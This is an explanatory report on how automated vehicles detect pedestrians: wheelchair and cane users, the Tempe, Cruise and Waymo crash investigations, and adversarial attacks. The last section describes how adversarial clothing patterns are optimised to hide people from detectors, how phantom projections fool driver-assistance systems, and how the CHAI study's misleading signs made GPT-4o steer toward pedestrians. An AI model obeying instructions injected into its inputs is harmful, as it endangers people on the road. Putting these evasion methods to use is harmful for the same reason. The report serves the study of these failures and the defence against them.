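Wheelchair users were already at greater risk than other pedestrians before cars had much automation. Medical Xpress (2015) reports estimates that 528 pedestrians in wheelchairs died in US road collisions between 2006 and 2012, and that their risk of death was about 36 percent higher than that of other pedestrians. Almost half of the fatal crashes happened at intersections, and 39 percent of those intersections had no traffic controls.

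A wheelchair user looks different from a standing pedestrian in a camera image. Their head is about 1.3 metres above the ground, lower than the 1.4-metre camera in the earlier examples, so on a flat road it always appears below the horizon. Their legs are bent, and the chair may hide part of them. The shape of the bounding box is less of a problem than it is for someone lying down. Seen from the side at 30 metres, a wheelchair user takes up roughly 37 by 43 pixels, and an upright preset box of the same area overlaps that with an IoU of about 0.53, compared with 0.21 for a person lying across the road.

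Researchers have lacked the images to test any of this. The *X-World* paper describes people with disabilities as entirely absent from large vision datasets. Two years later, *AVA*, a workshop announcement on accessibility and computer vision by Ohn-Bar, Gurari and colleagues, described people with mobility aids as "mostly absent" from large pedestrian datasets. Even when a dataset labels wheelchair users, its benchmark may leave them out of the scoring.

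To fill the gap, the X-World team added wheelchairs and canes to CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They made 28 new models of these aids and animated the people using them, including blind people who tap or sweep a cane from side to side. They then recorded forty hours of simulated travel through five towns, with cameras on a car and at pavement height. For a comparison with reality, they took pictures from 80 internet videos and other public sources:

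| | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 72,000 | 383 |
| Pedestrians | 224,951 | 1,494 |
| Wheelchair users | 18,803 | 264 |
| Cane users | 25,575 | 209 |

The models had to perform instance segmentation, which means marking the exact pixels of each object instead of drawing a box around it, and to separate the person from the aid. The team reports "a general failure to detect canes", even with ample training data. In the orchard results, by contrast, more examples of unusual poses seemed to help a good deal.

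Part of the reason is probably that a white cane is only a little over a centimetre thick. With the camera from the earlier examples, it would be less than half a pixel wide at 30 metres and little more than one pixel wide at 10. Extra training images can't restore detail that the camera didn't record, but a higher-resolution camera could capture more of it.

An automated vehicle can miss a cane and still detect the person holding it. Missing the cane matters more for path prediction than for detection, because other road users can tell from the cane that the person may not have seen the car and may take longer at the kerb while feeling for the edge.

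Later results from the same project were no better. *Towards Robust and Perceptual Inclusive Mobile Robots* (Ohn-Bar, 2023), a project poster, reports that leading perception models failed on people with mobility aids. Entries in an open competition had reached "up to 8% on cane", presumably a measure of segmentation accuracy. Models have improved a lot since 2023, so the figure may be out of date. It also measures how well models mark canes, so it can't be converted into a miss rate for the people using them. There seems to be no published miss rate for wheelchair users from any production AEB system.

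Detection is not always the problem. The X-World paper describes a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that stopped on a kerb ramp in 2019 and blocked a student in a wheelchair, leaving her in the road among moving traffic. Even a robot that detected her perfectly could have made the same mistake if nobody had programmed it to keep ramps clear.

### The friend who travels backwards

In a much-repeated story, an automated vehicle's software chooses to drive into a woman who moves her wheelchair backwards. The story comes from Jutta Treviranus, founder of the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Canada, but few written sources document it.

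The earliest account, *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (Treviranus, 2017), describes one wheelchair user but reports no test. Treviranus's friend Adam, who has cerebral palsy, propels himself backwards with his feet. He is faster than most pedestrians, looks over his shoulder and doesn't keep to a straight line. At intersections, well-meaning strangers sometimes grab his wheelchair and push him back onto the pavement. Treviranus predicts that machines are unlikely to understand him any better, because developers often remove unusual cases from their data as noise. She also announces a contest, due to start that October, in which machine-learning systems would face secret tests on untypical cases.

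By June 2019, she was presenting the story as her own experience. The slides from her talk, Funktionsrätt Sverige's *Artificial intelligence that does not discriminate* (2019), mention a "pivotal, galvanizing moment of alarm", followed by "Alice and the unexpected" and a remark that the problem goes beyond automated vehicles. They don't describe a method or give any data.

*Addressing disability and ableist bias in AVs*, a policy brief from the American disability-rights organisation DREDF, gives a fuller account. According to the brief, a researcher showed a model "visual captures" of a friend who pushes herself backwards in a wheelchair. The model failed to recognise her as a person and indicated that the vehicle should continue through the intersection, which would have hit her. DREDF calls this evidence anecdotal. The passage doesn't identify the model or say how many images it received,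 whether they were stills or video, or how it performed with other wheelchair users.

The friend is Adam in 2017, Alice in 2019 and "herself" in the brief. These could be different people or one person under changed names. Treviranus most likely ran the test in the two years after the summer of 2017, since she would probably have mentioned an earlier test in her 2017 article on this subject. The models of that time are long obsolete. The story is good evidence that somebody saw a worrying failure, but it doesn't show how often automated vehicles failed to recognise wheelchair users then, or how often they fail now.

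The worry behind it is still reasonable. The lack of training images makes it plausible that a detector would fail to recognise the woman as a person. A car could also wrongly predict that she will move the way she faces. Tracking alone wouldn't cause that error, since her successive positions show which way she is going, but a prediction model that also uses the direction of her body could make it. If she moved backward at 1.5 metres per second and the model predicted the same speed forward, it would misplace her by 6 metres after two seconds. The X-World simulator lets researchers set how a wheelchair user moves, so anyone with a current detector and prediction model could run the test that Treviranus's story lacks.

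## What have crash investigations found?

Investigators have reconstructed two crashes in enough detail to show what an automated driving system computed about a pedestrian in the seconds before it hit her. In Tempe in 2018, an Uber test vehicle detected a woman more than five seconds before hitting her but never labelled her a pedestrian. In San Francisco in 2023, another car threw a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi lost track of her, hit her, and then dragged her because its software had miscalculated her position. In a third crash, in Santa Monica in January 2026, the car apparently didn't misread anything.

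Unlike the benchmarks and track tests, crash investigations examine injuries on public roads. But they cover only a handful of events, and most of their data come from the companies whose cars were involved.

### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue at a place without a crosswalk. The Uber vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90, was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph. Its automated driving system was in control, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the vehicle's own records to show how the system classified her:

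| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane | None |
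| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer round her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

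Some press accounts list "pedestrian" among the labels, but it appears nowhere in the NTSB's table.

The first label came from the radar and all the later ones from the lidar. Herzberg becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact, so for the first three and a half seconds the system probably had only laser points and radar echoes to distinguish a woman with a bicycle from a car. A human driver might have seen her sooner, because investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than a dashcam video of the crash suggests.

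The software needed the pedestrian's sideways velocity to predict that she would walk into the car's lane, but each time it changed her label, it treated her as a new object with no history. When the label changed from "other" to "vehicle" 4.2 seconds before impact, for example, the system had no velocity for her and predicted that she would stay where she was. By 3.9 seconds before impact it had a short history again, but because it had labeled her a vehicle, it predicted that she would continue along the lane.

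Even if the system had kept Herzberg's tracking history, it might not have predicted her path correctly. It classified her as a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. At a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, she would have moved about a metre and a half towards the car's lane in that time, yet the system still predicted that she would travel along the next lane. It evidently gave more weight to the goal it associated with bicycles than to her observed motion.

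Labelling Herzberg a pedestrian would probably have helped, even though Uber hadn't programmed the system to account for jaywalking. The system assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from a person's observed velocity, but only if it had continuously labelled them a pedestrian. The NTSB gives inconsistent accounts of how the missing crosswalk affected the system. In one passage, it says the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. In others, it says the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking. The second account fits the NTSB's description of the software better. If it is right, the wrong labels and the missing goal were separate faults.

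Jaywalking was a realistic possibility at the crash site. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet to the north and the next one 2,700 feet to the south, and a decorative brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a footpath. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and the company trained them for such encounters.

About 1.5 seconds before impact, the system treated Herzberg as a stationary object partly in the lane, so it planned to pass her on the right. She was walking from left to right, into that path.

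### Why didn't the Uber vehicle brake?

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system calculated that a collision was imminent and began the one-second delay described earlier, which Uber called "action suppression". It did not alert the operator until that second was over. It then applied a second rule, under which the car would only slow gradually if the maximum braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The car slowed from 45 to 39 mph mainly because it had already planned a right turn at the next junction.

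In addition to the delay, Uber limited how quickly the braking could build up. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s², but the deceleration could rise by only 5 m/s² each second, so it took 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg 1.2 seconds before impact. If it had started braking then under those limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. Under the limit Uber adopted after the crash, which lets braking build up four times as fast, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. These figures leave out any delay in the brakes themselves.

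The Volvo's factory-fitted AEB might have done better, but Uber's system disabled it whenever the system was driving. According to Volvo and Uber, the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its AEB active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The simulated car slowed enough for her to walk clear in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

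The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo was assessing its own product. The AEB's pedestrian function was also designed for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when the simulated braking began. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provided independent support with a physical test. It drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

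Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with software that kept an object's history when its label changed and could predict that a pedestrian would cross at any point on the road. The software no longer held back emergency braking, and the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking stayed on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and braked in time. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Uber had made these changes in response to the crash and knew which case the software had to pass.

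### What the NTSB blamed

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It did not include the misreading in the probable cause. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it.

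The Board also blamed Uber for inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of its operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It traced all three to the company's "inadequate safety culture". Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash, and it rarely checked the video recordings of its operators. Other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not sufficiently oversee automated vehicle testing.

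The NTSB does include the wrong labels in its findings, where it says that Uber failed to manage a foreseeable limitation. It reasons that a system under development will make such errors, so the developer must provide other safeguards. That makes sense for preventing crashes, but it also means that a database with one cause per crash would list the Tempe crash under distraction, and anyone using it to count perception errors would miss the crash.

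### A woman thrown into the next lane

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi with no passengers and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side in San Francisco when a traffic light turned green. On the far side of the junction, a woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the taxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the taxi's lane.

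The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the technical causes of the crash for Cruise (2024), which blacked out many passages before publishing the analysis. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Carnegie Mellon University engineer Koopman (2024) combined Exponent's timeline with one from a law firm's report on Cruise's response, and judged the car more harshly than Exponent had.

The taxi's perception had worked until the Nissan hit the woman. The system had tracked her for about 35 seconds and labelled her as a pedestrian. It also correctly predicted that she would leave its lane in time, so the taxi accelerated from 5.5 to about 13.5 mph while she was crossing in front of it. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

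Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the system had predicted paths for both that were consistent with a collision. But it compared those paths only with the taxi's own path, not with each other. Cruise employees later called the scenario an "insane hypothetical", while Koopman considers it quite foreseeable that a car will knock a pedestrian into another lane.

The pedestrian went over the Nissan's bonnet and onto its roof, and within a second of that impact the taxi was detecting her only intermittently. She landed face down in its lane, about 6.5 metres ahead, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The system last labelled her a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the taxi hit her. It began steering and braking 0.05 seconds later because it had detected occupied space ahead, not because of that label. Cruise had programmed it to treat an unidentified object as a possible person, which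 was safer than Uber's approach, but with so little time left the taxi had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her.

### Could the taxi have stopped?

Exponent calculates that, allowing for the delay in the brakes, a braking command could have prevented contact as late as 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in the lane. The Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before that, so the taxi could have stopped in time if its system had responded to the first collision within those 2.1 seconds. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that the taxi might have hit her even if it had responded to the Nissan's collision.

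If the robotaxi had waited until the pedestrian landed, it would have needed to respond instantly. Koopman emphasizes that the system instead took about half a second to respond. In a shorter article, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) accepts that some delay may be unavoidable and that quicker reactions have to be weighed against braking for false alarms. Even a slightly quicker response would probably have reduced the harm.

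Exponent also says that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her. It assumes that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop from that speed. A driver could still stop in time even though these add up to more than the 2.9 seconds between the two impacts, because a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. The taxi was about 23 metres from the point of impact when the Nissan hit the woman. A driver who reacted in 2 seconds would have travelled about 16 metres before braking and 5 while braking, and would have stopped about 2 metres short. A driver who took 3 seconds would have hit her. On these figures, some attentive drivers could have stopped in time if they saw the first collision.

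### Why the taxi moved again

The taxi ran over the woman and stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent attributes this second movement to an error in locating her. When the software registers an impact, it uses the object's latest tracked position to determine which side of the car was hit. But she was lying so close to the front of the car that the lidar sensors could no longer detect most of her body. Only one raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane, was still in view. The software computed that she was beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact.

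The classification mattered because Cruise had programmed the taxi to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person, but to move to the outermost lane and stop there, out of traffic, after a side impact. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position and moved the car on.

In the San Francisco crash, the missing "pedestrian" label made no difference at this stage, because after a collision the software treated everything that wasn't a motor vehicle as a vulnerable person. A correct label would not have helped unless the software also located the pedestrian correctly. The Tempe vehicle, by contrast, detected Herzberg throughout but mislabelled her.

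A wide-angle camera on the left side of the taxi captured the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the car's final stop. The system briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Koopman infers that its training data apparently had no examples of legs sticking out from under the vehicle. That is plausible because researchers have few training images of people on the ground, but Exponent's published findings don't confirm it. A detector that found the legs would have prevented the dragging only if Cruise had also programmed the car to remain stopped in response.

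Another clue came two seconds after the taxi set off again, when its left front wheel began to spin because the woman's body was resisting the car's movement. The software registered a traction problem. Two seconds later, a mismatch between the wheel speeds triggered a fault mode that stopped the car. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Exponent says an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise's remote staff could have made the same judgement, but the car was already moving by the time they connected. Koopman recommends that, after an injury, a driverless car wait for a person's approval before moving. He also wants the software to account for people it was tracking moments earlier but has since lost.

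### A child behind an SUV

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child who was running across the street to an elementary school in Santa Monica. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports that it happened during the morning drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The child had minor injuries and walked to the pavement.

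Waymo says its car detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge from behind a tall SUV, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. If this is accurate, the SUV hid the child from the car's sensors, so the car didn't misread the child and a better detector would have made little difference. However, unlike the Tempe crash, this one has no published investigation against which to check the company's account.

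The approach speed may have mattered more than detection. With steady braking at 7 m/s², a car travelling at 16 mph would have stopped just short of the child, in the same distance that a car takes to slow from 17 to 6 mph. The reported speeds are approximate, so the exact margin is unreliable, but driving slightly slower near a school could have prevented the collision.

Waymo also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This presumably means a driver approaching at the same speed. If so, the comparison covers only reaction and braking, not whether a careful driver would have slowed down earlier on seeing double-parked cars and a crossing guard outside a school.

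Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that NHTSA opened a federal inquiry on 29 January into how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times, including whether they keep to the speed limit. The agency is also examining what the car did after the impact.

### Other incidents

In a less serious incident in May 2025, an electric scooter rider in San Francisco ran into a driverless Zoox taxi and fell to the ground beside it. As in the second half of the Cruise crash, the car then started moving again next to the fallen person. It completed its turn without touching the rider again, but Zoox recalled its software to stop its vehicles from moving off when someone might be that close.

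A Waymo taxi killed a cat in San Francisco in similar circumstances in 2025. Video shows that the cat was under the stationary car for several seconds before it pulled away, while a woman crouched beside the car and tried to lure the cat out, according to the Los Angeles Times. A cat is much smaller than a person, so the incident is weak evidence of how well the car would detect someone lying there, but it suggests that the area under a car can be a blind spot even when nothing unusual has happened beforehand.

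The best-known pedestrian death involving Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" happened in November 2023 near Rimrock, Arizona. Despite its name, the function only assists a human driver, who remains responsible for driving. A Tesla Model Y using it hit and killed a 71-year-old woman who had stopped on a highway to help after an earlier crash. The sun was low and causing glare. The crash was one of those that prompted NHTSA to open an investigation in October 2024 into how the function performs in glare, fog and airborne dust. Someone standing on a highway is in an unusual place, but glare can hide a person anywhere, so the crash isn't good evidence that the location caused the failure. Separating the two causes would take a record like the one from Tempe, which shows how the system labeled the pedestrian and predicted her path at each moment.

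The cause is also hard to determine in Waymo's school bus violations, which involved no collisions. Blad reports that by late January 2026 the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 cases of Waymo taxis illegally passing buses that had stopped for pupils, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine. The violations in Austin continued after Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December to update their software, and the NTSB opened an investigation. The cars may have failed to recognise the buses' stop signals, or they may have recognised them and planned the wrong response, and video from the bus would look the same in either case.

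### What can crash rates show?

Robotaxis appear to injure far fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do. The most detailed comparison is a peer-reviewed 2025 paper by Waymo's own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. Over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, they report 92 percent fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries than their benchmark for human drivers in the same cities. The paper covers only Waymo, so the result can't be applied to Cruise, Zoox or Tesla.

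A low overall rate doesn't show that the cars recognise people in unusual poses, because such people make up a tiny share of the pedestrians the cars encounter. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a fleet drives 100 million miles and comes across someone lying in its lane once every 10 million miles. It would have only ten such encounters. If the cars failed in 26 percent of them on average, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance that all ten ended safely.

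The crash rate also reflects everything else a robotaxi does well or badly. A robotaxi could have fewer pedestrian crashes than a human driver because it avoids speeding and drunk driving, even if it is worse at recognising someone on the ground.

A crash history can miss a weakness in how software handles pedestrians, as Uber's did before the Tempe crash. According to the NTSB, Uber's test vehicles had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33, another vehicle hit the test vehicle. In two, the test vehicle hit a bollard or a parked car, and in the other two a passer-by vandalised it. No test vehicle hit a pedestrian in these incidents, although the fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times with software that didn't treat crossing the road as a jaywalker's goal. Presumably the operators usually took over in time, or the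 pedestrians kept out of the way. Near misses and takeovers could have revealed the weakness, but they don't appear in a list of crashes.

Reports can also leave out the most important part of a crash. Koopman notes that Cruise's first two mandatory reports to NHTSA on the San Francisco collision did not mention that the robotaxi had dragged the woman. Anyone relying on them would have learned that a human driver had knocked a pedestrian in front of a robotaxi, but nothing about the side-impact error, the wrong map label or the legs in the camera image.

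Even with complete records, attributing a crash to perception requires judging whether it would still have happened if the system had read the person correctly. The Tempe crash probably would not have, since the vehicle had more than five seconds to slow down, but an attentive operator could probably have prevented it too. In San Francisco, locating the pedestrian correctly would probably have prevented the dragging but not the first impact. The number of crashes attributed to perception therefore depends on how one classifies crashes with several causes, and on whether one counts the impact and the dragging as one event or two.

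## Can someone cause a misreading on purpose?

Researchers have found two ways to deceive a car on purpose, though nobody in the crashes described so far was trying to do so. Someone can wear or hold a pattern that hides them from a detector, or add a false person or a false instruction to the scene. The evidence on hiding comes from tests of research detectors on edited pictures and phone videos, and from one study with a simulated car. The evidence on false people includes tests of two commercial driver-assistance systems. None of these studies tested a driverless taxi.

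### An odd outfit and an optimised pattern

An adversarial pattern confuses a detector by design, whereas an umbrella or an inflatable costume may do so by chance. To make the pattern, software adjusts its colours until the detector's scores for the wearer fall. The detector's network stays fixed throughout, unlike in ordinary training. The software tries the pattern on thousands of pictures of people, randomly varying the pattern's size, angle and brightness so that the result doesn't depend on one viewpoint.

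Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, look for the pattern P with the lowest value of

L(P) = average over pictures and viewing conditions of Σᵢ max(sᵢ + 1, 0)²

Here sᵢ is the detector's score for its i-th candidate box, and a positive score means the box contains a person. A score of 2 adds 9 to the sum, a score of −0.5 adds 0.25, and anything below −1 adds nothing, because the detector already rejects that box by a clear margin. The sum covers every candidate box because hundreds may overlap one person, and if the pattern suppressed only the highest-scoring box, the detector would keep the next one.

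Wu and colleagues also tested whether any strange picture on the chest would stop a detector from finding a person. In edited images, the average precision of the detector YOLOv2 for people was 63.6 out of 100 without a patch, 48.0 with a plain grey patch, 43.4 with part of a Seurat painting that resembles the optimised pattern, and 10.7 with the pattern itself. The grey patch and the painting therefore lowered precision by 16 to 20 points, and the optimised pattern lowered it by 33 more than the painting did. The pattern performed poorly when the researchers printed it on a poster and held it upside down, so its effect seems to depend on something specific that the detector has learned.

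### From a cardboard square to whole outfits

This line of work began with *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019), which tested a square pattern designed to hide people from a detector. The researchers pasted the pattern digitally onto photographs of pedestrians, and the detector YOLOv2 then found only 26 percent of the people it had found before, compared with 87 percent when the square contained random noise. They also filmed people holding a copy printed on cardboard, about 40 centimetres square. It seemed to work well if held in the right place, but they didn't count how often the detector missed the person.

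Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt!*, printed a pattern on a T-shirt and filmed the wearer walking with one or two people in ordinary clothes. A year later, *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) also took account of wrinkles, the curve of the body and partial cover. These are the shares of test images in which the pattern hid the wearer:

| Study | Worn or held | Detector | Edited images | Real photographs or video |
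|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | Cardboard square | YOLOv2 | 74% | Not counted |
| Xu and colleagues | T-shirt | YOLOv2 | 74% | 57% |
| Xu and colleagues | T-shirt | Faster R-CNN | 61% | 47% |
| Wu and colleagues | Sweatshirt | YOLOv2 | – | About 50% |
| *3D Invisible Cloak* | Printed clothes | YOLOv2 | 87% | Up to 100% standing still, 77% moving |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Xu and colleagues used a confidence threshold of 0.7, so a wearer who scored 0.6 counted as hidden, while Thys and colleagues used 0.4. But Xu and colleagues were stricter in another way, because they counted a success only if the detector still found the person in ordinary clothes.

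Later designs cover the whole garment. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from cloth printed with an adversarial texture, because earlier patches could become much less effective when the viewing angle changed. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023) presented textures that look like ordinary camouflage. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, optimised a shirt, trousers and hat over a whole simulated walk instead of single images. However, their simulated camera pointed down at an angle of 40 to 70 degrees from 4 metres away, which suits a surveillance camera but not a car.

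Two papers from 2026 are more relevant to driving. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) placed a computer-generated figure in camouflage clothing against street scenes recorded from cars. They tested several kinds of detector, including the recent YOLO26, and report an average attack success rate of 86.2 percent. They also made the clothing and report that it works at various distances and angles. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothing that hid volunteers from several detectors that combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one. Adding a thermal camera therefore doesn't guarantee protection against a deliberate attack, even if it helps to find someone lying on a dark road.

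The original patch worked less often when other people tested it. It hid the person in 74 percent of cases in the study by Thys and colleagues, who designed it, but in 18 percent when Xu and colleagues filmed it printed on a T-shirt, and in 12.6 percent in the *AdvTiles* comparison. The conditions differed, and a patch designed for flat cardboard is at a disadvantage on cloth. But the newest success rates also come from the people who designed the clothing, and may fall in the same way when others test it.

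### Why the effect fades

Distance removes the detail that the pattern depends on. With the camera from the earlier examples, a pattern 40 centimetres wide covers 100 pixels at 4 metres but only 19 at 20.7 metres, the distance a car at 50 km/h needed to stop. Xu and colleagues found that their T-shirt worked well up to 4 metres, and that the camera couldn't capture the pattern clearly beyond 7. These limits would be longer for a car, because the researchers shrank their phone videos to 416 pixels across. If the phone's view was about 60 degrees wide, the pattern at 7 metres covered as many pixels as it would at about 19 metres with the earlier camera. That is still less than the stopping distance, so a car at 50 km/h could probably have detected the wearer in time to stop.

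The viewing angle matters at least as much. The T-shirt worked within about 20 degrees of a frontal view, and its success rate fell sharply at 30 degrees, where the body began to hide part of the print. People usually cross the road at a right angle, side-on to approaching cars, so a pattern on the chest is nearly useless in most crossings. Posture can also hide the print. The T-shirt succeeded in 63 percent of images of someone running on the spot but only 32 percent of images of someone sitting.

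Researchers disagree about how to deal with folds in the fabric. Xu and colleagues filmed a checkerboard T-shirt to record how cloth deforms on a moving body and used this when optimising their pattern. Leaving the deformations out reduced success against YOLOv2 from 57 to 37 percent in real videos. Wu and colleagues tried the same mathematical model of deformation, but it made their patterns worse, apparently because it made the optimisation harder. They attributed most of the drop in success between edited and real pictures to camera effects such as pixelation, image processing and compression. When they printed both the photographs and the patterns on paper, which removes the effect of a moving body, the patterns worked only slightly better than on full-size posters.

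The greatest obstacle is that an attacker doesn't usually know which detector a car uses. In edited images, Xu and colleagues' patterns succeeded only 10 to 13 percent of the time against a detector they weren't designed for. Also in edited images, a pattern that Wu and colleagues designed for YOLOv2 transferred better, cutting the average precision of a version of Faster R-CNN from 82.2 to 21.5. Against printed posters, however, that detector was the most robust of those they tested. An attacker could buy the car and experiment on it, but a software update might make the resulting pattern ineffective.

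Lowering a detector's score for "person" may also fail to hide someone from a car. *VFACamou* (2026), a paper on clothing meant to fool drones, points out that the detector may still return an accurately placed box. If that box gets another label, the car can still treat it as an obstacle, although it may predict the person's path wrongly, as Uber's system did in Tempe.

### False people and false instructions

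Making a car detect a person who isn't there can be easier than hiding a real one. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (January 2020), the first version of their research, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested two driver-assistance systems, Tesla's in a Model X and the Mobileye 630. Both treated images without any depth as real objects. The paper also describes a projection that could make a car steer into the oncoming lane. According to Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020), light projections of road signs or pedestrians made the Tesla stop without warning.

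The image doesn't need to last long. Nassi and colleagues say on their web page that Tesla's Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road for a stop sign that appeared in a billboard advertisement for 0.125 seconds. Vumetric instead gives 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye device. A human driver might easily overlook an image shown for either length of time.

Nassi told Spencer (2020), in *'Phantom' menace endangers AV passengers, says study*, "This is not a bug." A system designed to brake for anything shaped like a person will brake for a good picture of one unless it also checks for depth or context. Waiting longer before braking would filter out brief phantoms but, like Uber's one-second delay, would use up stopping distance when the person is real. The researchers therefore built a model that examines an object's surroundings, surface and reflected light. It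 had an AUC of 0.99, meaning it would rank a random phantom as more suspicious than a random real object 99 percent of the time. Tesla has replaced much of its software since 2020, so its current cars may react differently.

Vision-language models can read, which gives an attacker another way to mislead them. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a sign with a misleading instruction could change such a model's decisions. They used GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5 to run DriveLM, a research system that answers questions about street images and then chooses an action. They added the signs to the images digitally, using words and colours that a search had found effective.

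They also printed signs for a small robot car whose way another robot blocked. The sign was either on the obstacle or beside it. These are the shares of images in which the model chose the action the attacker wanted, with street images that the search hadn't used:

| Test | Model | No sign | Misleading sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street images | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| Street images | InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 51.3% |
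| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot car, sign beside the obstacle | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL2.5 chose the wrong action in a third of the street images even without a sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points to its error rate. GPT-4o did much better without the sign but much worse with it. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable on new images because it reads text better. If they are right, newer models won't necessarily be safer, since they presumably read signs even better.

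In these tests, the model can fail even when it detects the person. In one street scene, GPT-4o identified the pedestrians on the crossing but chose to turn left towards them because the sign instructed it to. In the robot test, it noted that driving forward could cause a collision, then concluded from the sign that it was safe to proceed.

A driving model has to follow some written instructions, because road workers use signs to direct traffic, so it needs to check whether an instruction makes sense given what is in front of the car. Burbano and colleagues used general-purpose models without specific training for driving, and they did not test them on a road vehicle. An automated driving system with a separate check for obstacles might brake regardless of the language model's output.

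### From a missed detection to a collision

Most of these studies count misses in single images, not over a car's whole approach. To test how much this matters, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how often detectors missed an object at various distances in real videos, then made a simulated car miss it at the same rates. The simulated car had a tracking program, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and a standard speed controller.

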